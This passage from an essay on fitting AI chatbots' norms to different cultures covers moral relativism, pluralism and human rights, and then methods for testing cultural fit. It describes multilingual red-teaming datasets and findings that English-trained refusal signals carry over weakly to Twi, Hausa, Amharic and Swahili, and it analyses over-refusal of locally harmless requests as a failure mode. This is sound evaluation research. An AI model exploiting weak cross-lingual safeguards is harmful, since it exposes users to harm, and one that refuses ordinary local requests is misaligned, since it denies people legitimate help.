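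Companies rarely make clear which role they have in mind. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the public documents for six families of models from five companies. The documents often left unclear who had chosen the models' objectives, and rarely explained which objective should take priority when two conflict. Coyne warns that a company can exploit this vagueness. For example, it could hire raters in ten countries, remove those who disagreed with head office and then advertise the result as globally representative. It would then be claiming an authority that its raters never had, and would seem to share with them the blame for the model's behaviour.

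### What disagreement does not prove

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes two claims that some people conflate when they conclude from moral disagreement that right and wrong vary from place to place. Descriptive relativism holds that moral disagreements between societies are deep, widespread and more significant than anything the societies agree on. Metaethical relativism holds that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. On this view, "polygamy is wrong" could be true in one society and false in another.

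Studies of raters can support only the first claim, and so far they support it weakly, because country explained little of the variation in raters' labels. The second claim also requires the premise that no amount of evidence and reasoning could settle some of these disagreements. People also disagree because they are misinformed, prejudiced or in different circumstances. Slave-owners and abolitionists disagreed about slavery, and few people now infer from this that slavery was right for the slave-owners. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, philosophers have used disagreement to argue for relativism, nihilism and several other views, including moral realism, which it is more often used to attack.

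Relativists have arguments for the extra premise. The philosopher David Velleman, for example, holds that communities divide human behaviour into kinds of action in different ways, so they may not be disagreeing about the same thing. This is quite plausible for condolences. An offer to pray for the dead may be a familiar act of comfort in one place and have no real equivalent in another. If so, two populations that prefer different messages are not contradicting each other. Velleman's view is less plausible for violence, because people in most places can recognise a beating.

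Even if metaethical relativism is true, it doesn't imply that a chatbot should adopt the norms of the place where its user lives. On the more common version of relativism, people properly judge others by the standards of their own group, so a Californian company could judge everyone by Californian standards. Tolerance is a separate moral claim, since a society's own morality may require it to correct its neighbours, and most philosophers think it is a mistake to derive tolerance from relativism.

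The American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947) shows the appeal and the difficulty of relativism. The anthropologist Melville Herskovits wrote it while the United Nations was preparing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He argued that standards and values are relative to the culture they come from, and that a declaration based on one culture's beliefs would not convince "the Indonesian, the African, the Indian, the Chinese". He had good reason to worry, because colonial powers had used the supposed inferiority of other cultures to justify exploiting and ruling millions of people.

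But the statement also calls for worldwide standards of freedom, based on the principle that people are free only when they live as their society defines freedom. It mentions that slave-owners wrote the American Declaration of Independence in a country whose social order included slavery. Under that principle, it is hard to see what complaint the slaves had. Herskovits suggested that people could restrain an oppressive government by appealing to their culture's deeper values, but this works only where those values oppose the oppression. His association later changed its position, and its *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* (1999) takes the Universal Declaration as a baseline and adds collective and cultural rights.

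### Universalism and pluralism

Moral universalism, which philosophers often call objectivism, holds that some moral judgements are true for everyone. It can explain why slavery was wrong even where most free people accepted it, and why someone can criticise their own society without merely misunderstanding its rules.

An AI company can accept universalism without having found the moral truth. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, observes that every major Western moral theory either has strongly counterintuitive implications in some situations or leaves much undecided. Universal principles can also call for different behaviour in different settings. For example, "Treat the bereaved kindly" could be true everywhere and still mean praying in some homes but not others.

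Value pluralism is a middle position, and its modern form owes much to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Pluralists hold that there are many real values and that no single one accounts for all the rest. Weinstock (1998), in *Moral pluralism*, explains that pluralists, unlike relativists, accept rational limits on what can count as a moral value. Respect for the sacred and freedom to criticise could both be real values, and two societies might balance them differently without either being mistaken, though a society that prized cruelty for its own sake would be. Pluralism describes many cultural disagreements well, but a developer who accepts it still needs a way to decide where the limits are.

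### Agreement for different reasons

Gabriel thinks developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could fairly share, rather than for the true moral theory. Even someone who had found the true theory could not expect to persuade everyone, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on those who remained unconvinced. He borrows the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on principles for a particular purpose but each supports them for their own religious or philosophical reasons.

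One could look for such a consensus separately in each country, but Gabriel gives three reasons why that isn't enough. Some oppressive practices have wide local support. Decent people in different societies still come into conflict over what is right. And AI may be too global a technology to divide along national borders, much as the internet kept its basic design despite national attempts to control it.

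Human rights are Gabriel's leading candidate for a global consensus. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, some because they see a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have reduced suffering in practice. He cites work that finds justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. People agree most broadly on protection from violence and bodily interference. Support is weaker for positive rights, such as a right to health care, though these would give designers more guidance.

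Human rights can therefore set a minimum standard, but they don't cover much of what a chatbot does, such as offering condolences tactfully. The doctrine also deals mainly with what states owe individuals, so someone has to work out what it requires of a model. A 2019 review of 84 AI ethics documents by Jobin and colleagues found that they converged on principles such as fairness and privacy, but differed substantially over what those principles meant and whom they covered. Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were under-represented. Gabriel therefore concludes that it may be premature to speak of an overlapping consensus on AI.

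Another of his proposals uses Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who might turn out to be a devout Catholic, an atheist or a gay teenager in a hostile town would have reason to reject any rule that leaves one of them unprotected from the others. The method is better for ruling out principles than for choosing between tolerable ones, and people disagree about what they would choose behind the veil.

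### Two objections to a common standard

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, doubt that a search for shared values will achieve much. They draw on the political theorist Michael Walzer, who argued that people learn a whole "thick" morality at once, rather than starting with a thin, common one and adding local customs to it. People therefore feel a breach of its local parts as keenly as a breach of the parts other cultures share. In this view, courts, manners and other ways of managing conflict hold societies together, even though their members never agree on fundamentals.

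Leibo and colleagues warn that a model designed to suit everyone may please no one and sound like a corporate helpline. They would prefer many models, with communities adapting a common base model to their own sense of what is appropriate. A comedy-writing app for a religiously conservative country would differ from one for a secular country.

Their plan still needs a common standard, because the provider of the base model remains responsible for "fundamental safety, ethical, and legal safeguards", and someone has to decide which safeguards are fundamental. They also concede that behaviour a society considers appropriate can be wrong, as it was in societies that accepted slavery. Their best answer is that people can negotiate a minimum standard without sharing a theory. They stress that a decision also has to keep the people who lose by it engaged in society. That seems right, and a company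 that publishes a list of universal values without consulting anyone is unlikely to achieve it.

Decolonial critics object to who defines universal norms. In *Decolonial AI Alignment*, Varshney (2023) argues that companies treat Western moral philosophy as universal when they train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and leave no room to ask "Helpful to whom?" He makes the same criticism of Anthropic's use of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in an early set of principles. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that talk of "human values" hides the choice of whose values to use.

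The history behind this criticism is real, but a norm's origin doesn't determine whether it is sound, and people in many traditions now defend human rights in their own terms. Varshney's alternative also includes universal norms. He draws on a Hindu distinction between two kinds of *dharma*, or right conduct. Common *dharma* includes telling the truth and not harming living beings, while particular *dharma* depends on a person's role and situation. A soldier, for example, may believe in not harming others and still kill in battle. Varshney's main complaint about companies' lists of harms is that they cover only common *dharma*, which is a reason to add particular norms to the universal ones rather than replace them.

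He is less convincing on the danger of having too few controls. He calls such worries paternalistic and cites an argument that open models add negligible risk to what people can already do. That argument concerned the models of 2023 and early 2024, so applying it to today's much more capable models requires new evidence.

### Manners, mockery and persecution

These positions differ less over particular cases than you would expect from their theories. Etiquette is the easiest kind of case. Leibo and colleagues note that many norms are arbitrary, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, yet people still mind when others break them. Whether a chatbot should address an older stranger by first name is a similar question. Following the local custom normally wrongs nobody, so a universalist can accept it as readily as a relativist, and local raters are the obvious source of evidence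 about it.

Manners sometimes burden particular people, though, and those customs deserve less deference. Leibo and colleagues cite research showing that women are more likely than men to be asked to do unrewarding tasks at work, and more likely to agree. A chatbot that always suggests asking a female colleague to take the minutes might seem polite to everyone in the office while adding to that burden.

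Religious offence is a harder case, because respect and free criticism can both be worth protecting. Raters from quadrants I and IV disagreed completely about the comment telling the Catholic Church to wise up. Coyne treats offensiveness as a matter of community standards, so both groups may have been right about their own communities. That doesn't settle whether a model should write such a comment on request. The Universal Declaration protects both religion and expression, and a right to practise a faith does not obviously include a right never to hear it criticised.

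Adapting to the setting can resolve part of the conflict. A model could avoid volunteering jokes about saints wherever believers would find them hurtful, and still explain the arguments against a doctrine to anyone who asks. Someone who is losing their faith in a devout town may have nobody else to ask. This compromise fails when the majority takes offence at what a minority believes or how it worships. A model that deferred to the majority out of respect for religion would then help silence the minority's religion.

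In a third kind of case, most people in a place approve of hostility to a minority. The comment congratulating Uganda on fighting homosexuality may be an example, since few raters outside quadrant I called it harmful. If a much larger survey found that most people in some country approved of such comments, it would be good evidence of local opinion, which a model should be able to report accurately. But the survey would tell us little about whether the hostility did harm, because the minority is small and members who answered might have hidden that they belonged to it.

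Gabriel points out that people have preferences about other people's private lives, and that automatically counting those preferences can deprive others of their freedom. The agreement on protection from violence is also most useful in such cases. If a user asks for help finding out which of his neighbours are gay so that a crowd can drive them out, the model should refuse in every country, whatever the local majority thinks.

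People agree much less on whether a model should tell a user in Kampala that homosexuality is morally acceptable. The model could instead describe the law and the main local and foreign views, including those of Ugandans who reject the prevailing one. Many universalists would say this fails to defend people in danger, while many religious conservatives would object to including the dissenting views at all. Neither human rights doctrine nor any survey of raters settles that dispute to everyone's satisfaction.

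A floor of this kind has to apply to the developer's own society too. If most people in a European country came to approve of driving out Muslims or migrants, the model should refuse to help with that too. Western standards of offence can also work against minorities. Leibo and colleagues cite evidence that human moderators and automated systems flag posts in African American English as offensive more often than other posts.

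### Who speaks for a culture

To follow a local norm, a developer needs someone to say what it is, and insiders often know things that outsiders miss. In *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn’t Be This Way*, Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025) imagine a Romanian boy who asks an AI system for male role models. The system names the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu because he played a significant part in the country's history, a mistake that many Romanians would have caught at once.

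But people within a tradition disagree, and some have more power than others. Varshney acknowledges that critics of Hindu moral philosophy point to the oppression of Dalits, the groups below the traditional caste hierarchy. He also acknowledges that Hindu nationalists have used decolonial arguments to justify hostility to Muslims, which he considers a perversion of those arguments. A developer in another country who asked for "the Hindu view" could easily hear from the nationalists first.

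Complaints about Western dominance need the same care. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) cites research in which Bangladeshi Facebook users felt that the platform's moderation favoured Western norms and unfairly censored minority views. Handing moderation to the Bangladeshi majority might reduce the influence of Western norms but lead to more censorship of minority views.

A representative sample helps, but a minority of 2% will still lose every majority vote in it. A survey that finds no dissent can also mislead. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may come to accept their deprivation. But an outsider could use this argument to dismiss any view they dislike. The argument is more persuasive when people had no way to answer privately or knew of no alternative.

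*Culture in the Code* (2026) concedes that anthropology often imposed outside categories on communities and mistook one culture's logic for a universal one. A developer that interviews a few community leaders and writes down "what Nigerians value" may be doing much the same. It should at least describe the norm as common rather than unanimous. It should also give dissenters the same help as anyone else, and not treat a Nigerian atheist as less Nigerian for being an atheist.

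### When the user wants something else

The bereaved user may not share the local norms. She may live in Manila and want nothing religious, or live in Stockholm and want a prayer. When the message is for her alone, there seems to be little reason for her neighbours' tastes to count. Gabriel mentions John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else, and a private condolence harms nobody. Her stated wishes should take priority over the local norm. If she hasn't said what she wants, the norm is at best a guess, and the model can ask her or choose words that would suit her whether or not she is religious.

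Other people's norms matter more once the model's words reach them. If a user wants a message for her devout aunt, the model might mention that the aunt would probably welcome a prayer, then write what the user decides. Leibo and colleagues similarly say that people may set up their own assistants to use language that others would find offensive, but that the group's norms apply when an assistant talks to someone else. They add that personal settings don't solve the harder problem, since societies tolerate an odd individual far more easily than a group the majority dislikes.

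There are limits to which of a user's wishes a model should follow, even in private. Leibo and colleagues worry about a companion chatbot that repeats a user's extremist jokes back to him until he begins to mean them. Gabriel doubts that a model should serve self-destructive wishes simply because someone has them. But families and governments also tell dissenters "it's for your own good", so developers should override a user's wishes only to prevent serious harm, not to correct opinions or tastes.

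### A working division

Developers can sort norms by who is harmed if the model gets a norm wrong, and whether that person has accepted that risk. This gives three groups, though people disagree about where some norms belong.

| What to do | Examples | Reason | Disputed border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold everywhere | Refuse to help with violence or persecution; don't dehumanise people | The victims have not consented, and people defend these norms from many traditions | Whether to criticise a discriminatory law or only describe it |
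| Adapt to the place | Forms of address; what counts as an insult; jokes the model volunteers | The purpose is widely shared, but custom decides how to achieve it | Customs that burden women, castes or other groups |
| Leave to the user | Religious or secular comfort; bluntness; jokes for private enjoyment | The effects fall mainly on the person asking | Self-harm, extremism and messages meant for others |

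Coyne's three roles help show whom a developer should consult about each group of norms. For norms that should hold everywhere, the developer needs evidence from a wide range of people about what harms them, and a decision by a body with a better claim to represent the world than the developer's own staff. For norms that vary by place, it needs evidence from people who live in each place, including minorities. For matters left to users, raters can suggest a sensible default, but the user should be able to change it.

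The set of norms that apply everywhere should stay small, because designers will be tempted to include their own habits. A preference for informal, upbeat answers may seem like common sense to a team that has never worked any other way. A developer who includes a norm should be able to name the people it protects and defend it to someone who doesn't share the company's culture. The opposite mistake is to call a norm local because enforcing it would be bad for business.

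Honesty shows how one value can fall into more than one group. There is a strong case for applying a general norm against deceiving people everywhere, and Varshney counts truthfulness as common *dharma*. But he also accepts that a doctor may lie to a patient to spare them a shock, which many doctors elsewhere would consider seriously wrong. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot what her test results mean, and her family has told it to hide that she is dying. Local custom might reasonably affect how gently the chatbot breaks the news and whether it first asks how much she wants to know. If she says she wants to know everything, it should tell her what the results show, because it is her life.

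## Testing whether a model's norms fit another population

A developer may decide that a chatbot should adapt its condolences for people in Manila but refuse to help with persecution anywhere. Testers check this by giving the model requests that people in the Philippines might make and judging its answers by standards that people there would recognise. Comparing a model's survey answers with national opinion, as researchers do with GlobalOpinionQA, is not enough, because a model can predict what Filipinos think about religion and still write a condolence that a Filipino mourner would dislike.

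### Four ways to fail

A model's norms can fit a population badly in four ways, and each leaves a different sign.

| Failure | Example | How it shows in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a local harm | The model repeats an insult that only local people recognise | Local raters object to answers that outsiders pass |
| Refusing what is locally harmless | It won't explain how to slaughter a goat at home for Eid | It declines requests that local raters consider ordinary |
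| Applying a foreign norm in advice | It tells a student in Lahore who is quarrelling with her parents to move out | Local raters find polite, safe answers unhelpful, and the answers barely change between countries |
| Applying a stereotype of the local norm | It tells her that a Pakistani daughter must obey | Answers depend on the country's name more than local people's own answers do, or override what the user wants |

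Testing for only one of these failures can mislead, because the easiest way for a model to avoid one is often to commit the opposite one. For example, a model can avoid missing local harms by refusing every request, or avoid stereotyping the user's country by ignoring it. Tests therefore need harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and users who reject the local custom as well as users who follow it.

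Ordinary safety tests also miss the last two failures, since advice to move out is neither offensive nor dangerous. A model that avoids religion by default when replying to the bereaved user in Manila may be applying a foreign norm, but filling the reply with references to saints may be applying a stereotype, which would be especially jarring if she belonged to the country's Muslim minority.

### Translated and locally written requests

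Translating an existing English test is the easiest way to begin. The requests are the same in every language, so if the translation is good, a lower score in Hindi than in English can't be due to harder questions. But the test will cover only harms that its original writers thought of, and a model can pass it without recognising any local ones.

*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) describes a test based on the Aya red-teaming dataset. Paid native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino wrote the dataset's harmful prompts, translated them into English and marked each harm as global or local. People across the world recognise a global harm as harmful, while fully understanding a local harm takes knowledge of a culture or its history.

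An overall score can conceal a model's poor performance on local harms. Suppose a test has 80 global harms and 20 local ones, and a model handles 95% of the global harms correctly but only 50% of the local ones. Its overall score would be 86%.

The accuracy of the labels depends on how well each writer knows other places. A Serbian speaker will recognise an insult that alludes to a Balkan war, but may not know whether Hindi speakers would recognise it too. Requests written separately in each language also differ in difficulty. A lower score in Serbian could mean that the model knows less about Serbia, or only that the Serbian requests were subtler.

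Rewriting translated requests in local terms is a compromise. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) prepared pairs of harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected a machine translation of each English question, then rewrote it as people around them would naturally put it. Comparing the two versions shows whether local phrasing affects a model, but not how the model handles a harm with no English counterpart, because every pair began as an English question.

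### Whether English safety training carries over

Oppong and colleagues used these pairs to examine what happens inside a model when it reads a request. Each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in space. The team averaged the points for harmful English requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result is the English refusal direction, which earlier research had linked to whether a model refuses. They then found the corresponding difference in each African language and calculated how much of the English direction it retained:

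$$\text{retained} = \frac{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{other}}}{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{English}}} \times 100\%$$

Here *r* is the difference between harmful and harmless requests in a language. A figure of 100% would mean that a request's harmfulness shifts the model as far along the English direction as it does in English. Zero would mean no shift along that direction, and a negative figure would mean a shift the opposite way.

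The main results cover 12 combinations of model and language, using three models with seven or eight billion parameters. With literal translations, 11 of the 12 retained less than 10%, including six with negative figures. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at 27%. Rewriting the requests in local terms never changed a figure by much more than three percentage points, so most of the loss came from the change of language rather than the local phrasing.

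Earlier studies had found that safety behaviour carries over from one language to another. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) reports that training models on English preferences against toxic text made them less toxic in other languages, even without examples in those languages. Oppong and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Xinpeng Wang and colleagues, which found that the refusal direction was universal across safety-aligned languages.

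Both sets of findings can hold because they concern different languages. The toxicity study covered only languages with a moderate or large supply of text, since its automatic toxicity scorer did not support the rest. It also found that English training carried over better to languages in which the model more reliably matched sentences with their translations. That suggests transfer depends on the model representing the two languages in similar ways. A model that has seen little Twi has had few chances to develop similar representations, so weak transfer to Twi is roughly what we would expect from the earlier explanation. The Swahili result appeared in Llama but not in the other two models, so the model seems to matter as well as the language.

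One study scored the text that models wrote, while the other measured internal activity, which is only indirect evidence about behaviour. Native speakers noticed that the models often repeated themselves or switched languages when replying in the four African languages, so a weak refusal signal may partly reflect poor understanding of the request. English was also the only well-supported language that Oppong and colleagues included. Without a figure for French, for example, it is hard to say how far below 100% a language's figure can fall before refusals stop working. Larger models may behave differently. The safest conclusion is that safeguards trained mainly in English can be weaker in languages a model knows less well.

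Even perfect transfer to another language would not show that norms fit the people who speak it. If norms learned from English-speaking raters reach Hindi intact, Hindi speakers get a model that refuses whatever those raters considered harmful. A developer would want that for requests to help with violence, but for jokes or family advice, the model could refuse what Hindi speakers consider harmless. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* acknowledges that its analysis did not cover culture-specific toxicity, so it leaves open whether the transferred norms fit speakers of other languages.

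### Stated and implied countries

Testers must also decide whether and how a prompt should indicate where the user lives. It can state the country, imply it through a place name or currency, or give no clue. Stating the country shows what a model can do with that information, but few people mention their country when asking for words of comfort. If the country is only implied, a poor answer may mean that the model failed to infer the country, or that it inferred the country but hadn't learned the norm.

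Models can score much higher on a test when the prompt indicates who the user is. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested 13 models on child safety with 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask, and a judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5. When nothing suggested that the user was a child, the models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31. Clues in the wording raised scores by 0.89 points on average, and stating the age raised them by a further 0.78. The same could easily happen with countries, and a test that names the country would then overstate how well a model serves people who don't mention theirs.

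To compare countries, Arif and colleagues did tell each model that it was answering a child in Pakistan, India, China or Nigeria. They kept everything in English so that a model's weak skills in other languages would not lower its scores. The judge then scored how well each answer suited the country. The table gives the results for five of the models.

| Model | Pakistan | India | China | Nigeria |
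|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 2.56 | 2.66 | 3.12 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 3.01 | 3.08 | 3.44 | 3.92 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.80 | 3.68 | 3.73 | 4.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.94 | 3.84 | 3.82 | 4.69 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 4.22 | 4.41 | 4.24 | 4.88 |

Every model scored highest for Nigeria, but this doesn't mean that models understand Nigeria best, because the judge applied different rules for each country. The researchers wrote these rules using sources such as UNICEF, the Pew Research Center and a website called the Cultural Atlas. They suggest that some countries' rules may have been easier for models to satisfy. On questions about self-harm, Qwen 3.6-27B, the best model overall, scored 4.78 for Nigeria and 2.51 for China, although it scored about 5 for both countries on harmless questions. A single demanding rule about where a Chinese child should seek help could produce a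 gap like that.

A model's English score is also a poor guide to how it will treat a child writing in Urdu. In a separate comparison, the team translated the questions that gave no hint of a child into Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu. Scores were significantly lower in Urdu than in the other languages, largely because the smaller models did badly. Llama 3.2-3B fell from 2.79 in English to 1.27 in Urdu. Some stronger models did better in Urdu than in English, with Gemma 4-31B rising from 2.82 to 3.34.

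Cultural fit can also conflict with protecting the child. Arif and colleagues examined 65 answers to questions in which a parent or relative might be causing harm, and 16 of them advised the child to turn to a parent or family member without qualification. A judge that scored only respect for family authority might approve those answers. The researchers therefore scored safety separately from cultural fit, and checked that none of their country rules overrode basic protections for children.

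The benchmark does not test whether models refuse requests that are harmless in one of the four countries but might look harmful elsewhere. A high score is therefore evidence about the models' advice, but provides little evidence about such refusals.

### Local raters and model judges

A model judge is cheap, but it has its own norms and depends on its designers' rules. Arif and colleagues compared seven candidate judges on the same 100 answers. On average, the other six gave scores 0.08 to 0.47 points higher than the one they chose. All but one of the gaps between Pakistan, India and China in the table above are smaller than 0.47. Strictness won't distort such a comparison if it is the same for every country, but a judge that is stricter about some countries' answers than others could easily create gaps of that size.

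Local raters know more about what people around them would accept, but a handful of them can't represent a country. The same team asked three raters from each country to compare 50 pairs of answers from two models and choose the better answer or rate the two equally good. On average, two Chinese raters agreed 62% of the time, two Pakistanis 60%, two Indians 48% and two Nigerians 33%, which is the rate expected if raters chose among the three options at random. One of the Nigerians rated the answers equally good in 64% of the pairs, and another did so in only 4%.

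The judge model gave Nigeria its highest scores, and Nigerian raters agreed with one another the least of any country's raters about what made an answer good. These raters chose between two models instead of scoring answers from 1 to 5, so their choices neither confirm nor refute the high scores. The disagreement would not have shown up with only one rater per country.

Reward models also judge answers, and their mistakes can affect training. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested them on CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 questions covering ten cultures. Each culture is represented by one language, so Spanish again represents both Madrid and Guatemala. For each question, a reward model must pick the one suitable answer out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

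The best result was 76.5% accuracy, from a large Qwen model that compares answers in words. The best conventional reward model reached 73.0%. The leading Qwen model did better in German (83.4%) and Thai (79.8%) than in English (71.5%). The models did consistently well on safety, where the prompts came from existing collections of toxic text. They had the most trouble with questions about values, where their results varied widely between cultures.

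Zhang, Chen and colleagues produced the unsuitable answers by giving models information about the wrong culture. A reward model can therefore do well by identifying which culture an answer describes, even if it can't predict whether people there would like the answer. In their own checks, they found that most reward models relied more on surface features, such as linguistic patterns and explicit cultural labels, than on cultural content. Such a model might score a condolence that mentions the Philippines higher than one that would comfort a Filipino.

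CARB seems to help in choosing a reward model. The team trained copies of a language model with 17 reward models and tested the results on three cultural benchmarks. CARB scores explained over 60% of the variation in those results, while scores on M-RewardBench, a translation of a general English benchmark, explained less than 10%. This is good evidence that translating a general test is a poor way to measure cultural fit. The strength of CARB's link to the results is less certain. The team used GPT-4o to help write and check CARB and also to grade the answers on two of the three cultural benchmarks, so part of the link may come from GPT-4o's preferences.

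### One right answer or several

CARB gives each question one right answer, which makes scoring simple but hides disagreement within a country. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) covers situations with more than one reasonable answer, in which a custom conflicts with what somebody would rather do. At a meal in India, for example, a guest might want to start while the food is hot, although custom is to wait for the host. The model has to choose between following the custom and allowing the preference.

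When prompted to balance customs against preferences on one set of items covering 149 countries, models allowed the preference in anywhere from 0.8% of cases (Mistral) to 34.2% (Llama). These rates depend heavily on the items and the wording, and Llama reached 78% in another of the paper's checks. The range therefore shows how much the models differ under one set of conditions, but not how strongly any of them favours custom in general.

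When the host and guest both wanted to ignore the custom, a group of larger models allowed them to 26% of the time. Requiring a custom that neither person wants looks a lot like the fourth failure, since the model's answer is based on an idea of the country rather than on what the two people want.

Llama's answers were most permissive of preferences in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the US, and least permissive in Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. This may reflect a stereotype that the second group of societies is rule-bound, but the items for each country involved different customs, and people may take some customs more seriously than others.

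Human answers can help separate these explanations. Borah and colleagues recruited 200 people from Brazil, India, South Africa, the UK and the US to judge 63 scenarios, some set in their own country and others in nearby or distant ones. Participants gave both what they would do themselves and what they thought most people would consider appropriate.

| Participants' country | Would follow the preference themselves | Thought following it was appropriate |
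|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42% | 30% |
| South Africa | 34% | 41% |
| India | 24% | 19% |
| UK | 24% | 22% |
| US | 23% | 27% |

Americans were no more likely than Indians to put their own preference first, despite the usual contrast between American individualism and Indian deference. The country where a scenario was set predicted people's answers better than the participant's own country, age or gender did. A model that treats countries differently is therefore not necessarily stereotyping them. To show stereotyping, testers would have to find that the model exaggerates the differences that people themselves report.

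The instructions identified which option followed the local expectation. That probably made participants more likely to call it appropriate, so the second column may understate how often people would think ignoring a custom is fine.

People agreed least about scenarios set in their own country. Borah and colleagues link this to psychological research showing that people see more variety in their own group than in others. High agreement among raters therefore doesn't prove that their labels are good. A panel of Britons might label Indian table manners more consistently than a panel of Indians would, because the Britons know fewer of the exceptions.

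The team then asked the models the same survey questions. Several usually picked the majority's answer but did not reproduce the share of people who disagreed with it. For example, if 75% of people would follow the custom in every scenario, a model that always followed it would match the majority every time but follow the custom 25 percentage points too often. The models' answers also did not reliably vary more in the scenarios that divided people. The highest correlation between variation in a model's answers and variation in people's answers was only 0.24.

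Asking a model to answer as someone of the participant's country, age and gender brought OLMo and Qwen closer to people's rates but moved DeepSeek further away. The form of the question also made a large difference, so a single score for a model's "respect for custom" would not mean much. Mistral had almost always followed custom in the main test, but on the survey questions its overall rate was among the closest to people's. OLMo had also mostly followed custom in the main test, but on the survey questions it chose the preference much more often than people did.

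The spread of people's answers is a better reference than the majority's choice, but a model shouldn't just copy it. Suppose 70% of mourners in Manila would like a prayer. A model that offered one to a random 70% of them would match the population exactly, but it would give 42% of mourners the kind of message they didn't want. The spread is more useful as evidence of which answers are acceptable and when the model should ask what someone wants.

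### A test for the condolences

A developer could combine these approaches to test how well a model writes condolences for people in Manila. Residents, including Muslims and people with no religion, would write the requests in Filipino and English. Each request would have three versions: one that names the city, one that only hints at it and one that gives no clue. Some requests would go against local custom, to test whether the model follows a stereotype instead of the request.

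Local raters would then say whether each message was acceptable, without knowing who or what wrote it. This measures portability more directly than asking them to choose the best message. They should also rate condolences written by other people in Manila, because no model can satisfy everyone. An 80% acceptance rate for the model leaves little room to improve if raters accept 85% of their neighbours' messages, but it is a poor result if they accept 98%.

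The number of raters matters as much as the number of requests. If about half the population would accept a message, a random sample of 100 raters would usually give a figure within ten percentage points of the true one. With four raters, as in each of the Indian groups in *Pluralis v0.1*, the margin is nearly 50 points. The developer should also break the results down by religion, since an overall acceptance rate of 90% might mean that every rater rejects an occasional message or that a tenth of the raters reject all of them.

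## Choosing a remedy

The right remedy for a model that fails the condolence test in Manila depends on the cause of the failure, and it may not need new raters. If the model avoids religion because of a line in a rubric, rewriting that line could fix the problem at almost no cost. A new rubric won't help much if the model has never learned which words local people find insulting. The choice of remedy also affects who has the power to set norms.

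### Recruiting more widely

The most direct way to fix gaps in a rater pool is to recruit the missing raters. Saakyan and colleagues recommend recruiting by cultural quadrant as well as by age, gender and ethnicity. If a developer can't ask raters about their values, it should record the country where they were born or have lived longest. The quotas need to be combined, so four quadrants, two genders and three age groups make 24 cells. A developer that fills each quadrant without balancing age and gender within it could end up comparing young men in one quadrant with older women in another.

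Quadrants suit a default meant for the whole world, but they are too coarse for a product aimed at one country. A developer could fill a quadrant's quota from a single country and learn nothing about the other countries in it. A developer building a chatbot for the Philippines would do better to recruit Filipinos, with quotas for religion and region.

Having every item rated in all four quadrants is expensive. If a developer has 10,000 items to label for safety, three ratings per item from each quadrant come to 120,000 ratings. A cheaper plan is to collect three ratings per item from one quadrant, flag the 30% of items that seem possibly sensitive, and collect three more ratings on each of those from each of the other three quadrants. That takes 30,000 + 27,000 = 57,000 ratings. But it misses any unflagged items that only people outside the first quadrant would object to.

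Even the full plan can often miss a quadrant's majority view. If 60% of a quadrant would call an item unsafe, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will call it unsafe only about 65% of the time. With 11 raters, the figure rises to about 75%.

How a developer combines the ratings also matters. Under a simple majority of all 12 ratings, the other quadrants would outvote one that objects, so the developer would pay for 120,000 ratings and repeat the original mistake. Treating an item as unsafe whenever any quadrant objects avoids this, but the majority in one quadrant could then stop the model from discussing homosexuality or criticising a church anywhere in the world. Keeping the quadrants' labels separate is better because the developer can then decide which objections should apply everywhere and which only locally.

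Wider recruitment gives people in neglected regions some influence, but the developer still writes the instructions, screens the candidates and decides how to count objections. The developer also has to collect more personal information. Saakyan and colleagues warn that this makes it easier to identify individual raters, which could be dangerous for someone who has labelled a comment about religion or homosexuality as harmless.

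A wider pool would probably produce different labels, but the studies of raters don't show how much better the resulting model would suit anyone.

### Models as substitute raters

Replacing the missing raters with a model would be far cheaper. Saakyan and colleagues tested this on 7,119 items from D3CODE, CREHate and DICES-990. For each item, a model predicted whether the majority in each available quadrant would probably call it unsafe. They trained two small models for the task, DeBERTa-Large (435 million parameters) and Gemma-3-4B (four billion). They also prompted two small reasoning models, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to answer as raters from each quadrant.

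They scored the predictions with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here precision is the share of "unsafe" predictions that are right, and recall is the share of unsafe items that the model finds. A model can do quite well on this measure by calling everything unsafe, so the team used that as a baseline. If a share *p* of the items is unsafe, the baseline has a precision of *p* and a recall of 1, which gives

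$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

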